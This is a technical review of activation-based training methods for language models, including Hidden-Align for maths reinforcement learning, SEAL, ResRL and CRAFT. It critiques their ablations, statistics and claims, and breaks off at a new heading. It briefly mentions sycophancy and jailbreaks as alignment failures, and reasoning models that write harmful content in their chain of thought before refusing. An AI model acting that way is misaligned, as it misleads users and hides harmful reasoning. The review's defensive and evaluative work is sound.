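*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, offers a different kind of evidence about whether activation losses are useful. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature and then proposed 1,601 training methods for ten alignment failures, including sycophancy and jailbreaks. The agents could use almost any training objective that fit within about 30 minutes on one GPU.

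Most methods used supervised fine-tuning (56%), preference optimisation (28%) or self-distillation (14%), and a few used reinforcement learning. The breakdown doesn't list a loss that matches activations, and the winning methods the study describes don't use one, though an individual proposal might have used one.

Some methods used activations in other ways. About 24% used steering, and the jailbreak methods combined fine-tuning with edits to a direction that controls refusal. The winning sycophancy method steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy to make a better teacher, then trained the model to match the teacher's output probabilities rather than its activations.

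In experiments on Qwen3.5-2B, Chen and colleagues tested how much each component mattered by restricting what the agents could use. They scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect one it closed.

| What the agents could use | Best score on sycophancy (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on public data | 6.0 |
| Fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5 |
| Fine-tuning plus matching a frozen copy's output probabilities | 18.7 |
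| Anything, including steering | 26.4 |

Matching output probabilities accounts for most of the improvement over plain fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues credit steering with most of the rest, because 74% of the methods in the unrestricted run used it. But each row comes from a single run, and in a related experiment, repeated runs varied by more than the gaps between conditions, so the last gain of 7.7 points is uncertain.

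The absence of activation losses is weak evidence that they wouldn't have worked, because the agents tended to choose the dominant approach in the literature for each failure. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one earlier approach that trains on the model's own non-sycophantic answers.

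## Does aligning attempts at the same problem improve reinforcement learning?

Wang and colleagues' method, Hidden-Align, adds an activation loss to DAPO and scores about 4 to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO alone on maths benchmarks. Unlike ACT, it can compare attempts sampled freely from the same prompt. However, the added loss uses only successful attempts, which it aligns with each other. A variant that aligned all the attempts with each other did little better than DAPO, but that experiment was a poor test of aligning failures with successes.

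### How Hidden-Align works

In the training problems, the model must put its final answer inside a LaTeX command, `\boxed{}`, so that the verifier can find it. The anchor token is the one just before the first `\boxed{}`. By then the model has finished its reasoning but hasn't started to write the answer.

Wang and colleagues chose this position after measuring how similar successful attempts are at each point in the text. In the last layer, the average cosine similarity between them was about 0.4 during the reasoning, 0.84 at the anchor token and above 0.9 in the answer itself. They also had Qwen3-4B attempt each of 1,000 problems ten times before any reinforcement learning. At the anchor token, pairs of successful attempts tended to be more similar than mixed pairs or pairs of failed attempts.

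Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The model makes ten attempts at each problem, and the verifier marks them.
2. All ten attempts contribute to the DAPO loss as usual.
3. For each successful attempt, the method takes the last-layer hidden state at the anchor token.
4. It averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of successful attempts and subtracts the result from 1.
5. It adds this number to the DAPO loss with a weight of 0.001.

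In symbols, with $P$ the set of pairs of successful attempts at a problem,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAPO}} + 0.001\Big(1 - \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\cos(h_i, h_j)\Big)$$

If four of the ten attempts succeed, they form six pairs. If fewer than two succeed, the method skips the alignment term, so it gives no direct help with the problems the model finds hardest. DAPO also filters out problems on which every attempt succeeds, so the alignment term presumably acts on problems with two to nine successes out of ten.

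The loss depends on all the successful attempts, but the attempts are too long to hold in memory together. Wang and colleagues solve this in two phases. The first runs the model over every attempt without computing gradients and stores the anchor states, scaled to length 1. The second runs the model over the successful attempts again, a few at a time, and computes gradients. Suppose attempts A, B and C succeeded. When the model processes A, the loss compares A's newly computed state with the stored states of B and C, and the gradient flows only through A's state. The model then processes B and C the same way. Each pair is compared twice, with the gradient flowing through a different member each time, so the total gradient is exactly what it would be with all three in memory.

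The stored states work like a stop-gradient within each comparison, but over the whole step every successful state moves toward the others, so there is no fixed target. The method may also add computation, because its first phase is a forward pass over every attempt. Wang and colleagues describe it as having zero overhead but publish no timings.

### What the gradient does, and whether it prevents collapse

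For two states with cosine similarity $s$, the gradient of the similarity with respect to $h_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial h_i} = \frac{1}{\lVert h_i\rVert}\big(\hat h_j - s\,\hat h_i\big), \qquad \text{with length } \frac{\sqrt{1-s^2}}{\lVert h_i\rVert}$$

where a hat marks a vector scaled to length 1. The length follows from $\lVert\hat h_j - s\hat h_i\rVert^2 = 1 - 2s^2 + s^2 = 1 - s^2$. For states of a given length, the pull is therefore proportional to 0.54 at the anchor token's typical similarity of 0.84. At a similarity of 0.99 it is only 0.14, which supports Wang and colleagues' argument that the answer tokens leave too little to align.

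The same formula gives 0.92 at a similarity of 0.4, so the pull would be strongest in the middle of the reasoning. A weak gradient therefore can't explain why those tokens are a poor choice. A better explanation is that there is no reason for the states to match, since one attempt may be adding up the notebooks while the other is still on the pens. A strong pull between them would then do more harm than a weak one.

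Wang and colleagues write that the projection term $s\,\hat h_i$ prevents the states from collapsing to a single point. The term only keeps the gradient from directly changing a state's length, so the states can still collapse to a single direction, which is the kind of collapse that matters here. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when all the states point in the same direction, and the pull between them weakens as they get closer but never reverses.

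The alignment loss also does nothing to keep the anchor directions for different problems distinct. It would be zero if the model produced the same anchor direction for every successful attempt at every problem, though the DAPO loss and the alignment loss's small weight may prevent that.

### Results on eight benchmarks

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on about 17,400 maths problems, with and without the alignment term. They tested the models on six sets of competition problems and two broader maths benchmarks, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

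| Model | Untrained | DAPO | DAPO + Hidden-Align | Gain over DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.82 | 37.37 | 41.20 | 3.83 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.53 | 51.97 | 58.16 | 6.19 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.76 | 60.26 | 65.68 | 5.42 |

(Average accuracy in %.)

Hidden-Align beat DAPO in all 24 comparisons, each of which tested one model on one benchmark. The gains range from 0.14 points, for the smallest model on AMC 2024, to 11.15 points, for the largest on AIME 2026. On Minerva, DAPO made the two larger models worse than they were before training. With Hidden-Align, the 4B model instead scored slightly higher than before training (56.62%, compared with 56.25%).

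A method that makes successful attempts more alike might be expected to reduce the variety of solutions. To check this, Wang and colleagues sampled 32 answers per problem and estimated pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Hidden-Align was ahead for most values of $k$ on all six competition sets. The published curves cover only the 4B model, although the paper's summary claims gains for all three models. They were also measured at a temperature of 0.2, which keeps the model close to its most likely tokens, so they are a weak test of how many different solutions it can find.

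The only worked example is a geometry problem from AIME 2024 whose answer is 104. The DAPO model got it right in 11 of 32 attempts and the Hidden-Align model in 26. The DAPO model's most common answer in these samples was already 104, since it gave the wrong answer 291 only eight times, although Wang and colleagues describe the change as shifting the dominant answer from 291 to 104. The example still fits the assumption that the model could already solve the problem, but not reliably.

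### Why aligning this state would help

The state that Hidden-Align aligns is an odd place to look for a decision about the answer, because it comes from the last layer and can directly influence only the next token. At the anchor, that token begins the `\boxed{}` command, whatever the answer is. The model then works out the answer at later positions, which draw on the earlier layers, not on this state.

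Hidden-Align must therefore work through the weights. Training makes the final anchor states more similar by changing the attention and MLP weights in the layers below, and the model uses those same weights to generate its reasoning.

Wang and colleagues instead think that alignment removes path-specific details at the moment of decision, leaving a shared "correct decision" representation, and that the variety of reasoning paths is unaffected because the reasoning comes earlier in the text. This is hard to reconcile with the size of the gains. By the anchor token, a failed attempt has usually already made its mistake. If training left the reasoning unchanged, it could only improve the final step of reading off the answer, which seems unlikely to add 11 points on AIME 2024. A change in the reasoning could also have changed its variety.

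The similarity at the anchor may also come from shared wording. The anchor token may be a dollar sign, a line break or the word "is", and two attempts that introduce the answer with the same phrase will have similar states for that reason alone. Successful attempts might end in more uniform ways than failed ones. Wang and colleagues don't compare attempts with the same last few words, so it isn't clear how much of the similarity is related to correctness.

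The Hidden-Align paper reports one control that tests whether matching outputs would work as well as matching hidden states. It replaces the hidden states in the loss with the logits, the scores for every token in the vocabulary. This version averaged 42.63% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.74% for DAPO and 49.68% for Hidden-Align. The paper concludes that the signal is specific to hidden states.

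The control doesn't separate the two ideas cleanly, because the logits are computed from the same state through the output matrix. With about 151,000 tokens and only a few thousand coordinates, that matrix normally keeps all the information in the state, though it stretches some directions far more than others. The control mainly changes how much each direction counts and how large the gradient is. Wang and colleagues kept the weight at 0.001, and Hidden-Align is extremely sensitive to that weight.

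### Pulling all attempts together, or pushing them apart

All the ablations use the 4B model and the same four benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2026, AMC 2024 and HMMT). The most relevant ablations change which attempts the loss compares and whether it pulls their activations together or pushes them apart.

| Loss at the anchor token | Average (%) | Benchmarks where it beat DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (DAPO) | 41.74 | – |
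| Pull successes together (Hidden-Align) | 49.68 | 4 of 4 |
| Push successes away from failures | 41.19 | 1 of 4 |
| Pull all attempts together | 42.61 | 3 of 4 |
| Push all attempts apart | 45.25 | 4 of 4 |
| Push failures away from each other | 44.42 | 3 of 4 |
| Hidden-Align + push successes away from failures | 42.30 | 3 of 4 |
| Hidden-Align + push failures away from each other | 47.02 | 4 of 4 |
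| Hidden-Align + push all attempts apart | 39.92 | 1 of 4 |

Wang and colleagues' cluster loss, which pulls all attempts together, comes closest to aligning failures with successes. It gained only 0.87 points, which looks like evidence against the idea, although the loss differs from the idea in several ways.

Suppose four of ten attempts succeed. There are 45 pairs: 6 of two successes, 24 of a success and a failure, and 15 of two failures. A third of the loss therefore pulls failures toward other failures, which may have nothing in common except being wrong. In the mixed pairs, the loss moves the successful and failed states toward each other equally.

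The cluster loss also reduces the weight on the six successful pairs, which were the part that worked. They now have 6/45 of the total weight, or about 0.00013. At a similar weight of 0.0001, Wang and colleagues found that Hidden-Align itself averaged 42.91%. The cluster result is therefore roughly what the successful pairs would have achieved alone, so it gives little indication of whether the mixed pairs helped or hurt. A cleaner experiment would use only the mixed pairs, hold the successful states fixed and tune the weight separately. It still couldn't include failed attempts that never reach a boxed answer, because they have no anchor token.

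The loss that pushes successes away from failures did slightly worse than DAPO. Wang and colleagues think it duplicates DAPO's advantages, which already treat the two groups differently. Redundancy would explain a lack of improvement, but not why adding this loss to Hidden-Align cut the average from 49.68% to 42.30%.

The most surprising result comes from the loss that pushes *all* attempts apart. It beat DAPO on all four benchmarks, by 3.5 points on average, even though it makes successful attempts less alike, the opposite of what Hidden-Align does. Wang and colleagues' statement that only alignment helps consistently is therefore wrong by their own figures. Combining the two losses did worse than either alone, and worse than DAPO.

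The DAPO baseline may have scored low by chance. Besides the final Hidden-Align, the paper tests 19 variants across its ablations and the logit control, and 14 of them beat the baseline. The median score of all 19 is 42.96%, so perhaps about a point of Hidden-Align's 7.9-point lead comes from a low baseline.

Another possibility is that the baseline lacked exploration. The published settings list 0.2 for both clipping bounds, so this version apparently leaves out DAPO's higher upper bound, which gives unlikely tokens more room to gain probability. A loss that keeps attempts different might make up for some of the missing exploration.

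Other work supports the idea that variety among successful attempts is useful. *DSDR*, by Wan, Shen and colleagues (2026), rewards correct attempts more when they differ from the rest of their group. Its diversity score gives equal weight to an attempt's distance from the others, measured with a separate text encoder, and the share of its formulas that appear in no other attempt. A cap on the bonus keeps it from outweighing correctness. Wan and colleagues report better accuracy and pass@k than DAPO.

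*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning narrows the range of correct solutions in particular, because those that are already likely get the largest updates. Lowering the reward for correct attempts in proportion to their log-probability improved both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k.

These results don't directly contradict Hidden-Align. Both methods encourage variety across whole solutions, while Hidden-Align encourages agreement at one token near the end, and a model could in principle do both. But the results are evidence against a general rule that successful attempts should become more alike inside the model. Ding and colleagues had the same concern when they chose a relative reward instead of matching states to a target.

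### A narrow optimum

Wang and colleagues also varied the position, the layer and the weight, and the gain largely disappeared whenever they changed one of them. The weight has the most striking results:

| Weight | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (%) | 41.74 | 42.91 | 43.76 | 49.68 | 40.43 | 35.86 |

At half the chosen weight, the gain falls from 7.9 points to 2.0. At five times the chosen weight, the model does worse than with DAPO alone, and at ten times, training broke down after step 100 (the table gives the score at step 80). The range of useful weights may be narrow, or the 49.68% may come from a lucky run in a range where the typical gain is smaller. Runs at weights of 0.0008 and 0.002 would help distinguish these explanations, but there are none.

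This sensitivity makes the other ablations hard to interpret, because they all use a weight of 0.001. Aligning the answer tokens gave 42.96%. If their similarity is about 0.99, the pull there is around a quarter of the pull at the anchor, roughly equivalent to a weight of 0.00026 at the anchor. Hidden-Align scored 42.91% and 43.76% at weights near that. The answer tokens might therefore do better with a larger weight, or they might be a bad place to align.

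The other two positions were the end of the response (40.99%) and one that is apparently, from its label, inside the `\boxed{}` command (43.92%). None of the labels refers to a token in the reasoning itself, so the claim that reasoning tokens are too dispersed to align is based on the similarity measurements, not on a training run.

Alignment at layer 36, the last, scored 49.68%, compared with 43.85% at layer 16, 43.88% at layer 24, 43.22% at layer 28 and 44.19% at layer 32. Every layer used the same weight, 0.001, but the gradient is inversely proportional to the length of the state, which usually changes a lot through a network, and the typical similarity also varies by layer. It therefore isn't clear whether alignment only works at the last layer or whether a weight of 0.001 only suits that layer.

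### How much could be noise?

The scores don't match the evaluation that the paper describes, which uses greedy decoding (the model always picks the most likely token) and one answer per problem. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one pass could score 46.67% (14 correct) or 50% (15 correct), but not the reported 48.12%.

The figure fits an average over 32 attempts per problem, since 462 correct answers out of 960 is 48.125%. This model's other AIME scores also fit. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) points out that outputs can vary even at temperature zero, so the scores could also be averages over repeated greedy passes. Either way, averaging would make the scores more reliable than those from a single pass. But if they come from sampling, they don't directly support the claim that alignment improves greedy decoding.

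Wang and colleagues' numbers are at least plausible. *CAST* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested the same untrained models in the same non-thinking mode, with 16 samples per problem. Qwen3-4B scored 20.83% on AIME 2024 and Qwen3-1.7B scored 12.71%, not far from the 24.79% and 14.27% that Wang and colleagues report. The DAPO baseline also doesn't look weak in absolute terms. Qwen3-1.7B reached 29.06% with it, while in Li and colleagues' experiments the same model reached 14.17% with GRPO and 24.58% with CAST. Those experiments trained only small add-on matrices for 300 steps.

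The choice of checkpoint is another source of bias. Both methods peaked after about 160 to 200 training steps and then declined. Wang and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each configuration, chosen by accuracy on a validation set that they don't describe. If that set overlaps with the benchmarks, the scores are too high. *AIPO* (2026) uses a safer procedure, choosing the checkpoint on a held-out part of the training data and never on the test sets.

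Reporting the best checkpoint probably inflates both sides' scores about equally. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), it added 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the paper's own methods, compared with a checkpoint at a fixed number of steps. Such a bias could raise the absolute scores without creating a 6-point difference.

Wang and colleagues show that under plain DAPO, successful attempts suddenly become much less similar around steps 400 to 500, while Hidden-Align keeps them similar. This can't explain the gain at the best-scoring checkpoints, which come long before those steps.

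The main weakness is that the paper gives no results for repeated training runs. The same DAPO and Hidden-Align scores appear in every ablation, which suggests a single run of each. Sampling 32 answers measures one trained model more precisely, but it doesn't show how different the next one would be. *What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses this distinction and uses the standard formula for the number of runs that each method needs,

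$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their random seed, and the two $z$ values set the allowed rates of false alarms and misses.

Nobody has published $\sigma$ for Hidden-Align, but other studies give an idea of its size. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), three GRPO runs of a 3-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 1.92 points on AIME 2024. The standard deviation of the four-benchmark average was 0.25 points for GRPO and 1.48 for the study's own method. *DASH* (2026), which uses self-distillation instead of reinforcement learning, trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with four seeds each and found standard deviations of 0.30 to 1.30 points on individual benchmarks.

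With $\sigma = 1.5$ and the usual 5% significance and 80% power, detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine runs per method. Most of the ablations, including the cluster loss, differ from the baseline by about that much or less, so their order means very little.

The 7.9-point lead is harder to attribute to chance, because it is nearly four times the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs, which would be about 2.1 points. If Wang and colleagues chose this configuration as the best of about twenty, luck could account for about 3 points of the lead, but hardly all of it. They also used the same weight for the 1.7B and 14B models, apparently without retuning it, and both improved. This is the best evidence that the effect is real, even if it is usually smaller than the headline results.

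All of these estimates take their noise levels from other training setups, and results could vary more in reinforcement learning with an added loss that is close to unstable. Repeating the 4B comparison with five seeds would resolve most of the uncertainty. Apparently no one outside the team has published a replication, and nobody has tried the method on tasks without a boxed answer, which would first require finding an equivalent of the anchor token.

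The nearest later method, *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026), uses an expert's solution to rank the correct attempts at a problem, which GRPO rewards equally. For each attempt, it computes a vector from the hidden states and the gradient at the output matrix, then measures how closely the vector's direction matches that of the vector for the expert's solution. Closer matches earn more reward. Like Hidden-Align, it first uses a verifier to remove failed attempts, so neither method tests whether failed attempts should move toward successful ones.

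## Should failed runs be drawn toward successful ones or pushed away from them?

Activation alignment is based on the assumption that a model's activations in failed runs should become more like those in successful ones. Several reinforcement learning methods are based on the opposite concern, that the two are already too similar. More training results support pushing them apart, mostly for agents, partly because hardly anyone has tried drawing together two attempts at the same task. But it isn't clear that the separation itself produced the gains, and other methods improve agents by compensating for this similarity without moving any activations.

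### The case for drawing them together

The argument has four steps, and the evidence gets thinner from one to the next:

1. A failed run often contains many sound steps, so only part of it needs to change. Comparisons of the text of agents' runs support this.
2. Where the run goes wrong, its activations differ from those of a run that goes right, and later layers act on the difference. Rana's experiments support this for one-line factual answers, but not yet for a step in a long solution.
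3. Giving the faulty activation its successful value lets the run succeed. Steering has done this for short answers and some robot tasks, though in the short answers the new activation may simply have contained the answer.
4. Training can build this change into the weights without harming runs that already succeed. ACT comes close for two wordings of a prompt. For two attempts at the same problem, the step is untested.

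Evidence for the first step comes from agents. In *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that many steps in failed runs closely resemble steps in successful ones, yet ordinary training penalises them. Their method uses a frozen text model to compare each step of a failed run with each step of a successful run from the same group, and gives the failed run's step extra reward if it matches a part of the successful run beyond those already credited. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method reached 93.7% success on ALFWorld and 74.8% on WebShop, compared with 86.7% and 65.0% for GiGPO, a variant of GRPO for agents. The GiGPO figures come from its own paper, not from a new run. In early experiments on maths and code, the method brought no clear improvement. Xu and colleagues think the text model couldn't tell a correct derivation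 step from a subtly wrong one, the distinction that matters most for reasoning. The method also matches steps by their text, and similar text doesn't guarantee similar activations.

Drawing failed runs toward successful ones would be easier if the direction from failure to success were similar for every pair. In *GEOALIGN*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) took pairs of attempts at the same prompt and subtracted the last-token state of the lower-reward attempt from that of the higher-reward one. The raw directions were scattered, with cosine similarities to their average spread around zero. A small network, trained on each batch to tell a direction from its reverse, mapped nearly 90% of them to directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a common direction. Its training partly explains this, but the network also classified more than 97% of held-out maths pairs correctly, so the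 directions share a signal. That signal could be as simple as whether the attempt ended normally or hit the length limit. GeoAlign uses the common direction only to choose training data, replacing the attempts least consistent with it with others at the same prompt. This raised Qwen3-4B's maths average from 54.78% to 55.94%. Qwen3-1.7B gained more when the researchers flipped 5% of the rewards (36.98% to 38.20%) than with clean rewards (39.81% to 40.44%). For activation alignment, the scatter matters more than these gains, because pulling every failed run along one raw direction would be wrong for most pairs.

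### The case for pushing them apart

The argument for separation also has four steps:

1. Successful and failed runs at the same task have similar activations. Measurements on agents support this, although probes can often still tell the runs apart.
2. When activations are similar, lowering the probability of a failed run also lowers that of successful runs. The mathematics supports this for the tokens that the runs share, but not for the tokens where they differ.
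3. This spillover makes training unstable or wastes its signal. The evidence is a correlation over time.
4. Pushing the activations apart reduces the spillover. Training with a separation loss has improved scores, but the published results don't show that spillover fell.

A second argument is that the trained model can't detect a faulty step if its activations are the same as after a sound one. This is plausible, but none of the methods below was tested for whether it helps the model catch more of its own errors.

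Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, work out the spillover for the output matrix, the weights that turn the final hidden state into token scores. Let $x$ be the hidden state from which the model produces a token. Let $\delta$ be a vector with one entry per vocabulary item: 1 for the token the model wrote and 0 for the rest, minus the predicted probabilities. The gradient of the token's log-probability is then $\delta x^\top$, and the overlap between the gradients of two tokens is

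$$\langle \delta_1 x_1^\top,\; \delta_2 x_2^\top \rangle = (\delta_1 \cdot \delta_2)\,(x_1 \cdot x_2)$$

If the two runs' hidden states are perpendicular, a small change made to this matrix for one run has no effect on the other. If they are similar, the effect depends on which tokens the two runs wrote.

The shopping problem shows both cases. Suppose the successful and failed runs have the same hidden state, of length 1, and the model gives two possible tokens a probability of 0.5 each. If both runs begin with the pens and write "4", then $\delta$ is (0.5, −0.5) for both, and the overlap is 0.5. Penalising the failed run with an advantage of −0.82 then spills over to the successful run, lowering the log-probability of its token by 0.41 times the step size.

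Now suppose the runs have reached "4 × 3 =", and the successful one writes 12 while the failed one writes 7. The two vectors are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), so the overlap is −0.5. Penalising the 7 *raises* the log-probability of the 12 by the same 0.41 times the step size. Similar activations therefore spread the penalty to steps the runs have in common, but they also carry the correction to the step where they differ. Making the states perpendicular would remove both effects. (The other weights in the network add effects of their own, which this formula leaves out.)

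### SEAL and the entropy cycle

The most detailed case for pushing failed runs away from successful ones comes from *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026). Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs. It usually falls early and stays low in maths training, but Li, Im and Li found that in agent training it falls, shoots up, subsides and then shoots up again. They saw this with several small Llama and Qwen models on ALFWorld, WebShop and a search task.

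They explain the cycle as follows. At first the model learns to format its commands correctly, and its runs become more uniform. Because the runs now have similar activations, penalties on failed runs also lower the probability of valid ones. That probability shifts to other outputs, including repeated sentences and product features that aren't on the web page. These outputs make the runs more varied and their activations less similar, so the penalties affect valid runs less and the model can concentrate on successful runs again. That makes the runs similar, and the cycle restarts. Some of the damage lasts, because a run with repeated sentences still earns a reward if it completes the task.

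Similarity alone can't produce the drop in probability. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of run $i$'s log-probability, and let $c_j$ be the average of $g_i \cdot g_j$ over the $G$ runs in the group. Under a small training step, the average log-probability of the group changes in proportion to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{G} A_j c_j$$

where $A_j$ is the advantage of run $j$. The advantages add up to zero, so if every run has the same $c_j$, the sum is zero however similar the runs are. Take the earlier group of four successes at about +1.22 and six failures at about −0.82. If $c_j$ is 1 for all ten runs, the penalties and rewards cancel. If it is 1.5 for the failures, the sum is about −2.45 and the average log-probability falls. The explanation therefore needs failed runs to be more strongly coupled to the group than successful ones.

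That was the case just before an eruption in Llama-3.2-3B's training on WebShop, but afterwards the pattern flattened and partly reversed. This is the most direct evidence for harmful spillover, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that something else changed both the coupling and the entropy.

The evidence that successful and failed runs overlap comes from two-dimensional plots of Qwen2.5-7B's average last-layer states, which can hide differences along other directions. In a different Qwen model, for example, Zhao and colleagues' linear probe separated successful from failed ALFWorld runs almost perfectly, though only at the last token.

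SEAL, the remedy that Li and colleagues propose, adds a small classifier that reads the hidden state at every token the model writes and predicts whether the run succeeded. If $p_{i,t}$ is the predicted probability of success at token $t$ of run $i$, and $z_i$ is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SEAL}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t}\Big[z_i \log p_{i,t} + (1 - z_i)\log(1 - p_{i,t})\Big]$$

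where $N$ is the total number of tokens. Training lowers this loss partly by changing the model's hidden states so that they are easier to classify. The finished model doesn't need the classifier, so it costs nothing extra to run.

States that are easy to classify can still be very similar. The vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but a classifier can separate them perfectly by the sign of the second coordinate. SEAL's loss can therefore be low even if spillover has barely changed. Li and colleagues report entropy curves, rates of degenerate text and task scores for SEAL, but none of these measures the overlap between gradients. The results may also have another explanation. Older reinforcement learning methods train a "critic" to predict success from the current state, and learning this may improve the model's representations even if successful and failed runs stay close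 together.

Averages over three training runs show how reliable the gains are:

| Model | Test | GRPO (%) | GRPO + SEAL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | ALFWorld | 91.29 ± 2.35 | 94.23 ± 2.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | WebShop | 67.11 ± 4.11 | 76.95 ± 3.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 82.20 ± 2.57 | 83.40 ± 2.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 76.95 ± 1.81 | 77.73 ± 1.17 |

Only the Llama model's gain on WebShop is clearly larger than the spread between runs. On seven question-answering datasets that require search, the average score rose from 44.37% to 48.36% for the Llama model and from 45.19% to 46.76% for the Qwen model.

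SEAL made the largest difference for Llama-3.2-1B on WebShop, where GRPO ended at 0% without it and 79.69% with it. GiGPO reached 75.00% there without SEAL, so the model could learn the task, and SEAL mainly helped by preventing a collapse. SEAL also worked over a wide range of loss weights, unlike Hidden-Align.

In these experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with GiGPO reached 71.88% on WebShop, compared with the 65.0% that Xu and colleagues quote. The two set-ups differ, for example in how many steps an episode may take, but part of the 9.8-point gain from crediting sound steps may come from a low baseline.

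Li and colleagues say this cycle doesn't occur in maths, so there is less reason to expect separating failed runs from successful ones to help there. It didn't help in maths when Wang and colleagues tried it in place of Hidden-Align's usual loss.

### ResRL: a lighter penalty where runs overlap

Lin and colleagues leave the activations where they are and change the penalties instead. They build on negative sample reinforcement (NSR), which learns mainly from penalising failed runs. That preserves the variety of a model's answers, but it makes spillover onto sound steps more of a concern. ResRL reduces the penalty on a failed token if its hidden state resembles those in successful runs:

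1. For each prompt, take hidden states from the second-to-last layer of the successful runs, rescale them and subtract their average.
2. From up to 4,096 of these states, find the 64 directions along which they vary most. These directions define the successful subspace.
3. For each token in a failed run, measure how much of its state $x$ lies outside that subspace. With $P_S$ the projection onto the subspace and $d$ the number of coordinates, this residual is $R = \frac{1}{d}\lVert (I - P_S)\,x \rVert^2$.
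4. Turn the residual into a weight between a chosen minimum and 1, and multiply the token's negative advantage by it.

The weight depends on where the residual falls between a low and a high cutoff for that prompt. Suppose the cutoffs are 0.5 and 4.5 and the minimum weight is 0.2. A token with a residual of 2.0 is 37.5% of the way between the cutoffs, so its weight is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.375 = 0.5$, and an advantage of −0.82 becomes −0.41. A token at or below the low cutoff gets the minimum weight, which reduces its penalty to a fifth.

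On six maths benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem, the average accuracies were:

| Model | Untrained (%) | GRPO (%) | NSR (%) | ResRL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.1 | 35.9 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 53.1 | 52.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.1 | 56.2 | 61.9 | 64.7 |

The 9.4% improvement over NSR that the paper reports for ResRL is relative, and amounts to 4.9 percentage points with the 4B model. Most of it comes from the competition problems. On MATH500, that model scored 77.8% both before and after training with ResRL, while FlowRL, another method that encourages variety, reached 84.7%. On ALFWorld, ResRL took Qwen2.5-7B to 86.7%, well above GRPO's 74.8% but below the 90.8% that Xu and colleagues quote for GiGPO, which the ResRL paper doesn't include as a baseline.

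ResRL also lowers the total penalty on failed runs, which alone could help. The main ablations change the number of directions, the layer and the cutoffs, but none randomly reassigns the same weights among failed tokens. The geometry still seems to matter somewhat, since 64 directions worked better than 8, 128 or 256.

ResRL could also penalize the token that causes the failure too lightly. In the shopping example, the state that produces the mistaken 7 comes right after "4 × 3 =", and a successful run may have a very similar state just before it writes 12. If so, the 7 would get a light penalty, although by the earlier calculation it is the token where a full penalty helps most. The later tokens in "30 + 7 = 37" follow correctly from the 7, but their states encode the wrong numbers and may lie further outside the successful subspace, so they could receive heavier penalties. Whether this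 happens depends on how early a coming mistake appears in the hidden states, which Lin and colleagues don't measure.

### CRAFT: separate first, then attract

CRAFT, the method in *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment*, uses both ideas, but it defines success as safe reasoning rather than a solved task. It is designed for reasoning models that write harmful content in their chain of thought and then refuse in the final reply. Each chain of thought in the training data is labeled safe, unsafe or "rethink", which means it isn't clearly harmful but needs a second look.

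A small network turns the hidden state at the last reasoning token into a vector $z$ of length 1. Contrastive training first arranges these vectors so that the three kinds of reasoning lie in different regions, each with its own centre $\mu$. GRPO then rewards the model for

$$R = \alpha \cos(z, \mu_{\text{safe}}) - \beta \cos(z, \mu_{\text{unsafe}}) + \gamma \cos(z, \mu_{\text{rethink}})$$

A second reward scores the safety of the final reply, and a third depends on how closely that score agrees with a safety estimate read from $z$. The contrastive stage establishes where safe reasoning lies, and the reward then draws new runs there. A method that pulls failed runs toward successful ones must similarly locate the successful runs, so separating the two groups first helps.

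On two jailbreak benchmarks, CRAFT lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average harmfulness score from 0.524 to 0.099, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best of six other defences reached 0.130. CRAFT's score rose to 0.279 without the reward for a safe final reply, to 0.353 without $R$, and to 0.371 without the agreement reward. The parts that use hidden states therefore seem to matter more than the part that scores text. But removing $R$ removes both the pull toward safe reasoning and the push away from unsafe reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show which of them matters.

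The paper includes a proof that this training can't settle on a model with safe replies and clearly unsafe hidden states. The proof assumes that training can shift $z$ slightly without changing what the model writes. If so, training could also raise $R$ slightly without making the reasoning any safer.

The "rethink" category is also a reason not to sort all runs into just successes and failures. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the average rethink state was 63.7 units from the safe average and 54.1 from the unsafe one, while those two were only 41.8 apart. The paper describes rethink states as lying between safe and unsafe ones, but this is true only along the line joining the two averages, and the rethink average is about 53 units from that line. If maths runs in which the model makes a mistake and corrects it also have distinctive states, pulling all runs toward the average clean solution could weaken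 the model's habit of correcting itself.

### Preference pairs

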